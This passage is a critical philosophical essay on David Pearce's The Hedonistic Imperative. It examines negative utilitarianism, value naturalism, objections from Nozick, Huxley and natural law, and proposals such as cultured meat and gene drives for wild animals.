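3. Moral judgements can be objectively true, because value and disvalue are real qualities of experience.
4. So people have an objective duty to change the biology of suffering as soon as they can.

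Premise 1 is a strong form of negative utilitarianism, on which relieving suffering is all that counts morally, not just the first priority. Pearce doesn't deny that happiness is pleasant or worth having, but he thinks its absence wrongs nobody. In his view, an empty universe would contain nothing bad, whereas suffering is "self-intimatingly wrong", meaning that anyone who suffers knows it is bad by feeling it. He thinks no amount of happiness for some could justify Auschwitz. He adds that people who feel all right, including himself as he writes and most of his readers, can't properly remember or imagine agony and so persuade themselves that the good in the world makes up for it.

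This last point is a good reason to distrust comfortable people's judgement, but someone in despair can't properly remember joy either. The unreliability of memory suggests that most of us give suffering too little weight, but it doesn't show that happiness has none.

Pearce knows that few readers will accept premise 1, and he argues that other utilitarians can support the same programme. The surest way to prevent unpleasant experience is to make minds that run on gradients of bliss, and a classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, would value that bliss too. Pearce also thinks the programme answers three standard complaints against utilitarianism: that it demands too much self-sacrifice, that it can justify murder or torture, and that nobody can calculate the distant effects of an action. Once suffering is impossible, generosity requires no sacrifice and no action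 can have terrible effects. But by then, as he says, there would be no need for morality. The complaints still apply in full to the centuries before that, when people would have to decide how much to sacrifice for the programme and what to risk.

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is in R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a reply to Karl Popper's proposal that ethics should demand the elimination of suffering rather than the promotion of happiness. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people will certainly suffer if humanity survives, so under negative utilitarianism the ruler would have a duty to use the weapon. Smart takes it for granted that this would be wicked. The same reasoning would justify painlessly murdering an individual, since it would spare the victim every future toothache and illness,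 and the state could license such killings so long as they caused no wider misery.

Pearce accepts the implication. In HI he writes that negative utilitarians would be obliged to end the world if they could and if this were "the only way to eliminate the suffering endemic to it". He proposes biotechnology as another way, but that doesn't answer Smart, because a painless end today would also prevent all the suffering between now and abolition, and Pearce expects several centuries of it. Someone who cares only about minimising suffering should therefore prefer the weapon, even if biotechnology would eventually work.

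In his 2025 interview, Pearce calls the thought experiment notorious and worries that discussing it harms the abolitionist project. He still believes it would have been better if life had never existed. He replies that "the world has no OFF switch" and that physicists have no means of making one, so negative utilitarians must act accordingly. This is a sensible reason for them not to try to destroy the world, but Smart asked what they should do if they had the weapon, and Pearce hasn't changed his answer to that question.

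A better defence is that the rival theories have the same problem. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) points out that classical utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly and replace them with slightly happier beings, such as genetically modified ones. This would be right even if the replacements suffered more in total, provided that their extra happiness outweighed the extra suffering, whereas negative utilitarianism would forbid the killing in that case. Knutsson concludes that Smart's argument gives no reason to prefer classical utilitarianism. He seems to be right, but his reply does not answer those who think that both theories go wrong by treating people as replaceable containers of experience.

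HI's conclusion doesn't depend on either theory. Pearce says that supporters needn't be utilitarians of any kind. Most moral views include a duty to relieve suffering when that doesn't require an unacceptable sacrifice. Smart's objection doesn't apply to this weaker premise, because killing everyone would be an unacceptable sacrifice. But the duty to abolish suffering then depends on what else we would have to give up, whereas in Pearce's own version no loss of happiness could count against it.

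### Value as a quality like redness

Premise 3 is meant to answer the objection that all this is only Pearce's opinion. The critic argues that the world as physics describes it contains no values, and that people project values onto it for reasons evolution explains. Pearce replies with value naturalism, which in HI means that value is a real quality of certain experiences and so part of the natural world.

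Pearce compares value to the colour red. A sleeper can see red in a dream, and a surgeon can make a patient see a red spot in the dark by stimulating the right part of the cortex. Pearce concludes that the redness people experience is a property of certain brain states, not of a tomato or the light it reflects. Redness depends on a mind, but brains are physical, so the world objectively contains redness, and a report of seeing red can be true or false. He thinks value works the same way. Some experiences feel worthwhile and others feel dreadful. In his view, these qualities also belong to brain states, people can report them truly or falsely, and engineers could one day produce the good ones in quantity.

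Pearce then raises four objections to his own theory, each of which he calls potentially devastating:

1. Value judgements are about the world. Someone who condemns slavery is talking about slavery, not about her own experience.
2. Value judgements conflict, and two contradictory judgements can't both be true.
3. Hitler sincerely found it valuable to persecute Jews, so the theory seems to imply that persecuting them was valuable.
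4. That people value something doesn't show that it is valuable.

Pearce answers the first three with a theory of perception in which nobody ever perceives the outside world. In his view, each brain runs a simulation, and waking differs from dreaming only in that signals from the senses help select what the simulation contains. He illustrates this with a race of sleepers who never wake and whose bodies act out their dreams. Natural selection favours sleepers whose dreams happen to match their surroundings, until the dreams are so orderly that the sleepers' bodies build skyscrapers and jumbo jets without anyone having seen the real world. Vinding calls this theory of perception "the master key" to Pearce's philosophy.

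If we are like the sleepers, the slavery that someone condemns is part of her own simulation, and her judgement is about her experience after all. Judgements made in two different simulations are about different things, so they can't contradict each other. The evil Hitler experienced was real, but it belonged to the monsters in his own simulation. He mistakenly attributed it to actual people, and because his brain controlled a body, more than fifty million of them died in the war. Pearce calls this mistake an "epistemic rather than evaluative failure".

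On this account, Hitler was wrong about the facts but not about values, and his victims never contradicted him, because he and they were talking about different things. Pearce concedes that the price may be "too high for comfort". He can still condemn Hitler for the effects of what he did, but those effects were on people outside Pearce's own simulation. If Pearce's judgements can be about those people, so could Hitler's, and he and his victims did contradict each other. If they can't, the statement that suffering is bad for all sentient creatures is only about the creatures in Pearce's simulation. HI's defence of value naturalism therefore rules out the moral judgements about other minds that HI needs.

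Even if the theory of perception were true and we experienced the world through a model in the brain, it wouldn't follow that we talk only about the model. People can refer to things they know only indirectly. Historians have never perceived Napoleon, yet they can disagree about whether he was a tyrant.

### From valued to valuable

Pearce gives a separate answer to the fourth objection, which doesn't depend on perception. Nobody asks whether an experience that feels painful is really painful, because feeling painful is all it takes for an experience to be painful. He argues that it makes just as little sense to ask whether an experience found valuable is really valuable.

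Pearce's comparison establishes less than he needs. If "valuable" names a felt quality, then a person who feels it can't be wrong that it is there. But a felt quality doesn't by itself create a duty. A tickle makes people want to do something about it, and nobody has a duty to. For there to be a duty, "valuable" has to mean something like "worth bringing about", and people can be wrong about that. A drug that made every activity feel profoundly worthwhile, including counting blades of grass, wouldn't make the counting important. For the same reason, it would prove little if future people found every moment of their lives valuable, as Pearce expects, since engineers would have designed them to find it so.

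Pearce's argument is stronger when it concerns suffering. A person in agony has a reason to want it to stop, and it would be absurd to tell her that it only seems bad. But the feeling itself gives a reason only to her. For it to give everyone else a reason too, Pearce has to add that suffering matters equally whoever feels it. In 2025 Pearce said that agony is bad "for anyone, anywhere" and that we fail to see this only because our knowledge is limited. Many people would accept that as a moral principle, but no one can learn it just from how an experience feels. HI claims less here than its reputation suggests. At the end of the chapter, Pearce claims only a "prima facie" case that what people value is intrinsically valuable, and admits that valuable experiences may all be "glorified tickles".

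The two halves of the ethical argument are also in tension. As a negative utilitarian, Pearce gives pleasure no moral value of its own, yet as a value naturalist he recommends the programme because it would eventually maximise intrinsic value in the universe. He can reconcile the two by saying that bliss is good but that nobody has a duty to produce it. He took roughly this line in 2007, saying that maximising "superhappiness" lacks the moral urgency of abolishing suffering. On this view, however, the ever-rising joy that HI also promises is desirable but not part of the imperative.

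By 2025 Pearce was arguing that negative utilitarians should also want to eliminate boredom, disappointment and the faintest regret that life isn't better, and that this requires "outrageously wonderful" lives. It doesn't seem to require them, because people who were always mildly content and never regretted anything would meet the standard just as well. Greater happiness might give them a safety margin above hedonic zero, but that is a reason for some margin, not an unlimited one.

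In the same interview, Pearce accepts the label of "lexical" negative utilitarian. On the lexical view, happiness counts only to break ties between options that involve equal suffering. That would give him a reason to maximise bliss once suffering is gone, because every remaining choice would be a tie. But he would also lose an advantage he claims over classical utilitarianism. He says classical utilitarianism would oblige a future superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation and turn its matter into whatever produces the most pleasure. The lexical view would also favour this if the destruction were painless, because neither option would involve suffering and the greater pleasure would break the tie.

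## Disputes over a life without suffering and over redesigning nature

Chapter Four of HI consists of 36 objections, each followed by Pearce's reply. He added to them over the years, and some replies are dated. One mentions the "recent excitement" over a gene for novelty-seeking, which geneticists reported in 1996. The last deals with Bostrom's argument, published in 2003, that we may be living in a computer simulation. The early replies are mostly short and breezy. Some later ones are several pages long and concede more, so anyone who reads only the first dozen will think Pearce is more confident than he is.

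Academic writers have often used HI as an example of transhumanism instead of arguing with it in detail. Huberman's *Happily Ever After* (2020), for instance, uses it to introduce the movement's hopes for lasting happiness. Many of the best objections come from people who weren't writing about Pearce.

### Does suffering give life depth?

Michael Hauskeller's *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman* (2010) replies to Stefan Sorgner, who had found deep similarities between Nietzsche and transhumanism. Hauskeller mentions HI once, as an example of the moral imperative behind the movement, and argues that Nietzsche had only contempt for such projects. On his reading, Nietzsche denied that happiness is better than suffering, and the "overhuman" is someone strong enough to accept reality with all its pain and to welcome living through it again. Sorosina (2022) calls the transhuman "only the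 contemporary face of the last man". In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the last men believe they have invented happiness and no longer attempt anything great.

Few of Pearce's critics would adopt Nietzsche's whole position. As Hauskeller points out, Nietzsche also scoffed at compassion and charity, and anyone who thinks doctors should treat depression already disagrees with him. But his prediction about the last man, that people who never suffer will stop trying to do anything difficult, doesn't depend on his other views. Pearce predicts the opposite. He expects people with more dopamine to be restless high-achievers who enjoy criticism because it no longer hurts. Jo Cameron's working life slightly supports this, but she is one person.

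Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived Auschwitz, gave a more humane defence of suffering in *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946). He argued that people can find meaning even in suffering they can't escape, but that when suffering is avoidable, the meaningful thing to do is to remove its cause. If biotechnology made all suffering avoidable, Frankl's argument would support using it.

Pearce thinks that much talk of growth through suffering is rationalisation. He imagines an artist who lost his legs twenty years ago and now calls the accident a blessing in disguise. Nobody would accept that bargain if offered it beforehand. People do accept hardship in advance, as when they train as surgeons, but they would presumably prefer to gain the same skill without the misery. There is also some evidence that people overestimate how much they have grown. In 2009 the psychologist Patricia Frazier and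 her colleagues questioned students before and after traumatic events, and found that the growth students reported was only weakly related to how much their answers had changed.

Grief is a harder case. Objection 23 concerns someone who stays ecstatic when a friend has a terrible accident. Pearce replies that the friend can't suffer either, and that a person with an enhanced will would work much harder than we could to restore her to full well-being. This answers the worry that happy people would neglect their friends, but Pearce chose an injury that can be repaired. If the friend dies, there is nothing to work for, and the survivor's mood dips from sublime to merely wonderful. Critics who find this chilling think grief is the right response to losing someone, whether or not it is useful, and that a person who felt wonderful would have failed to take in what had happened.

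Pearce denies that feelings can be right or wrong in this way. When another objector says that pure bliss is unwarranted in a world that contained Auschwitz, he asks whether happiness needs justifying any more than the experience of redness does. Yet he also wants people in paradise to be happy about things and to love each other. Love seems to involve caring what happens to someone, and it is unclear what that caring would consist of if no feeling about the person's death were more fitting than any other.

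Pearce answers the objection that a permanently blissful person "would no longer be me" by saying that nobody refuses a £20 million lottery prize for fear that somebody else will enjoy it. But according to HI, lottery winners soon return to their usual mood. If winning leaves a person's temperament unchanged, the example can't show that she would still be the same person after her temperament was replaced.

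### Wireheads, soma and the experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not merely feel as if we had done them. He thought we also want to be a certain kind of person and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't make. If he is right, how life feels from the inside isn't all that matters.

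In Chapter Four, Pearce answers an objector who would "rather stay in touch with Reality", though he doesn't name Nozick. He first replies that, on his theory of perception, nobody is in direct touch with reality. That doesn't help, because even on that theory the senses connect a waking person to the world, and Nozick's machine would cut that connection. His other reply, that "Socratic intellectual heavyweights can be happy too", is much better, because feeling well doesn't require delusion. Someone who writes a real novel while feeling marvellous has everything Nozick asked for. Nozick's argument is therefore an objection to the theory that only experience has value, but not to abolishing suffering.

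Our reluctance to plug in may also come partly from preferring the life we already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question, asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their lives so far inside such a machine. When he told them nothing about the life outside, close to half said they would stay.

But Pearce is less committed to real life than his reply suggests. In Chapter Three he calls a combination of programmed euphoria and virtual reality "an awesomely good prospect". This combination is close to Nozick's machine with better brain chemistry. He also calls wireheading "a legitimate lifestyle choice" in the utilitarian sense, though he keeps it out of his main proposal. He complains that the image of a rat pressing a lever for days has come to represent all of HI. The rat neglects food, sleep and sex, whereas gradients of bliss would leave people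 active and interested in many things.

The difference is real, but nearly all of Pearce's reasons for preferring gradients are practical. Wireheads can't look after themselves, would have fewer children than everyone else, and couldn't mount rescue missions to suffering creatures on other planets. It would also be harder to persuade the public to accept constant bliss. None of these reasons implies that anything is wrong with a wirehead's life once machines do all the work. Pearce accepts this in a later reply, allowing that our distant descendants may give up gradients for "some kind of ceaseless rapture". His practical reasons therefore don't answer the objection that wireheading is empty.

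In his later article *Reinventing Cockaigne* (2012), named after the medieval land of plenty, Hauskeller argues that transhumanism persuades people largely through old utopian images, and that this undermines its claim to critical rationality. HI fits this description well, which offers an explanation of its appeal. Pearce promises the music-lover celestial music and the sensualist better sex. In Objection 14, he considers whether all this is "rhetorical camouflage" for pleasure. He partly admits it, saying that if such "idols" motivate people to act, they "will have more than served their purpose". This is a good reason to read the ornate passages warily, though an argument can be sound even if people accept it for bad reasons.

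Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) raises the worry that contented people would be easy to control. Its citizens take soma, a drug that removes every discontent, and the state conditions them from birth to like their assigned work. Pearce replies that soma is a tranquilliser, whereas his programme would energise people. He cites evidence that drugs like Prozac raise an animal's rank in its group, and concludes that happier people would be harder to exploit. But rank is relative. A monkey can rise above the others when it alone gets the drug, but if they all get it, one of them must still rank lowest. Confident people may submit less readily, but these experiments can't show that a whole population would be harder to exploit.

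Huxley's citizens are also content because other people decided what would make them happy. Pearce would let individuals choose what to be happy about, yet he expects society to require "some form of neuro-architectural planning permission". He doesn't say who would grant it, and an authority that could approve or reject people's desires would have little need to sedate them.

### Could abolition be voluntary?

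Pearce promises that nobody will have to be happy against their will. In reply to Objection 29, he argues that all involuntary suffering *should* end and predicts that all suffering *will* end, because hardly anyone will choose it once there is an alternative. He compares those who might refuse with patients who decline an anaesthetic before major surgery. He also argues on utilitarian grounds that forcing happiness on people would defeat its own purpose, since even a hint of compulsion distresses them and turns them against the project.

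This argument protects people only if they would notice and mind the treatment, so it gives no reason against one that is given secretly or that removes the capacity to resent it. Pearce partly recognizes this problem, noting that we already override the wishes of toddlers and pets for their own good, and that we might look just as simple to a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He says libertarians must presumably let people go on hurting themselves, and admits that this is hard to reconcile with utilitarianism.

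Objection 32, which Pearce has the objector call possibly fatal, is that some people will go on having children in the old way. Pearce grants that suffering will persist as long as they do. His answer is that once science conquers ageing, the planet will fill up and every society will have to control births. He puts the Earth's limit at 50 to 100 billion people. He calls the idea uncomfortable for a libertarian and admits that *The Hedonistic Imperative* "ducks the question" of how the controls would work.

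Even if Pearce is right about ageing, a limit on the number of children doesn't determine their genes. Parents allowed one child could still conceive it naturally. To end suffering, the authorities would have to make permission depend on the child's genome, or every couple would have to choose the right genes unprompted. Abolition could therefore start voluntarily, but it probably couldn't become universal while remaining voluntary. Pearce suggests in Chapter Three that parents who refuse gene therapy for a child likely to become depressed may be accused of child abuse, which hints at how pressure might build.

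A child can't consent to genes her parents choose, and Pearce points out that children conceived by chance can't consent to theirs either. He adds that nobody would deliberately pass on a chronic pain syndrome to leave a child "free to choose". The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), accepted genetic intervention to prevent serious disease, because we can assume that the future person would agree. He objected to parents designing a child to suit their own preferences, since the child could never fully regard her life as her own work. On this view, parents may remove a strong disposition to severe depression but may not choose a cheerful temperament. Pearce rejects this distinction because he thinks ordinary moods are an illness too.

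Some critics say that the project offends human dignity regardless of who consents to it. Many such objections come from the natural law tradition, named in the title of Nathan Adams's *An unnatural assault on natural law* (2004), which appeared in a Christian collection on dignity and biotechnology. Natural law theorists hold that human beings have a proper form and proper ends, which people can discover by reason and ought to respect. *Liberation Biology, Lost in the Cosmos*, published in The New Atlantis, presents a similar but secular view. It draws on Leon Kass and Hans Jonas, who argue that we experience ourselves as beings with "a given and meaningful bodily and psychic form", and not as empty selves free to become anything.

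Pearce answers that war, rape and infanticide are natural as well, and that nothing the laws of physics allow can be unnatural. This works against people who think whatever happens in nature is good, but not against natural law theorists, who hold that murder is contrary to human nature however often it happens. The better question to ask them is why the capacity for despair should be part of our proper form. A defender could say sorrow belongs to love, as in the case of the dead friend, but it's hard to say anything similar about cluster headaches. The dignity objection is therefore much stronger against abolishing every unpleasant feeling than against abolishing the worst ones.

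### Farm animals and the end of the slaughterhouse

HI's plan for animals begins with farming. Pearce says that hundreds of millions of animals live in factory farms, which he compares to the camps of the Third Reich. Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, so his figure was far too low. He expects biotechnology, rather than moral argument, to end the practice. He predicts that within about a century it will produce food indistinguishable from meat or tastier, and that people will find the case for animals overwhelming once they no longer have to give anything up. He thinks this will happen even if the rest of HI is wrong.

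Companies can now grow meat from animal cells, but they are far from replacing farms. Singapore approved the first sale in 2020, and the United States followed in 2023. By the end of 2025, seven American states and Italy had passed bans, some of them temporary, and cultured meat was still sold only in tiny quantities. Believer Meats, which had built a large factory in North Carolina, closed that December. The bans count against Pearce's expectation that technology would bypass politics, since legislators acted to protect farmers before the product was cheap enough to threaten them. None of this refutes him, though, because much of his century remains.

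### Predators, contraception and gene drives

Wild animals would still starve, fall ill and get eaten. In the reserves that people chose to keep, Pearce would let herbivores graze and control their numbers with long-acting contraceptives. He would have people stop breeding predators. He says cats are no more to blame for torturing mice than Nazis were for persecuting Jews, "given the equations of physics", but that this is no reason to let either continue. The comparison is offensive and doesn't help his argument. Unlike a cat, which needs meat and can't understand a mouse's pain, Nazis could have lived without killing Jews and could understand what they were doing. His argument needs only the claim that it's bad for a mouse to be tortured, whether or not anyone is to blame.

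Jozef Keulartz, a Dutch environmental philosopher, traces the debate over predation in *Should the Lion Eat Straw Like the Ox?* (2016). In the nineteenth century, David Ritchie argued that if animals had rights, we would have to protect prey from predators, which he considered absurd. Most defenders of animals have looked for a way to avoid that conclusion, but Pearce accepts it. Keulartz's survey ends with Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, who treat wild animals as sovereign communities that outsiders may help in an emergency but shouldn't take over.

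Sovereignty makes sense for a group that can look after its members, so it fits elephants better than fish. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season, but in a stable population an average of only two of her offspring live to breed. The philosopher Oscar Horta has objected that wild communities are more like failed states than sovereign ones. The same numbers are also a problem for Pearce, because without predators nearly all young cod would still have to die of something else, unless contraception cut each female's output to about a millionth of what it is now.

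Ecologists also object that predators hold other species in check in ways that are hard to replace. After hunters wiped out sea otters along parts of the Pacific coast, sea urchins multiplied and ate the kelp forests that sheltered many other animals. In a 2014 interview, Pearce granted that predators do a useful job and asked whether people could do it with less suffering. Perhaps they could for large mammals in a fenced reserve. Managers in South Africa already give elephants contraceptive injections by dart, but that method can't be used on sea urchins. Many ecologists would object to losing predators even if the substitute worked, because they value wild species for their own sake. Pearce does not, and he remarks that most people could bear to lose a few hundred thousand species of beetle.

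In his later plans, Pearce replaced HI's nanobots with gene drives, which would spread variants that reduce pain, even among small and remote animals. An ordinary gene variant passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all of them inherit it. If 1% of the chromosomes in a randomly mating population carry a perfect drive, the share without it squares every generation, falling from 0.99 to 0.99² = 0.98 and then to 0.99⁴ = 0.96. After nine generations it is 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%, so more than 99% of the chromosomes carry the drive.

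Gene drives work only in species that reproduce sexually, and they can spread harmful traits. A perfect drive can spread even when it starts out rare and its carriers leave only slightly more than half as many offspring as other animals, because the copying makes up for the loss. A low-pain variant could therefore spread through a species while making its members worse at avoiding injury. Any mutation that blocked the drive would then have an advantage, and natural selection might bring pain back.

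Pearce defends taking such risks by comparing suffering to surgery before anaesthesia. Doctors across the world adopted ether and chloroform within about a year of the first public demonstration in 1846, without waiting decades for safety trials, and they were right. But they could try ether on one patient at a time and stop if it went badly. A gene drive that has spread through a species is very hard to reverse, although researchers have designed versions that should die out after some generations.

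By the end of 2025 nobody had released an engineered gene drive into the wild. The most advanced projects aim to suppress malaria mosquitoes, which is much easier to defend than engineering fish to feel no pain. Even so, in August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso halted the work of Target Malaria, a research consortium that had just released modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive.

### Which disputes could evidence settle?

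Pearce concedes in reply to Objection 26 that unpleasant feeling may turn out to be indispensable for some kinds of judgement or self-examination. That is a question about how minds work, and so are several others in these disputes:

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Do people who rarely feel distress persevere, love and judge as well as others? | Long-term studies of very cheerful people and of any others like Jo Cameron |
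| Would nearly all parents choose a happier temperament for their children? | What parents do when clinics can offer it safely |
| Can contraception do the work of predators? | Trials on islands or in fenced reserves |
| Would low-pain variants last in the wild? | Caged populations, with predators, over many generations |
| Will people give up farmed meat for cultured meat? | Sales once it costs no more than farmed meat |

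No experiment could show whether grief is the right response to a friend's death, whether a happy life inside Nozick's experience machine lacks anything worth having, or whether wild species have value apart from the animals in them. People could agree on every answer in the table and still disagree about these questions.

Compulsion raises both empirical and moral questions. If a tenth of parents refused to edit their children's genes, geneticists could estimate how much suffering would continue as a result. Whether anyone would be entitled to overrule those parents is a moral question, on which Pearce's libertarian and utilitarian commitments conflict.
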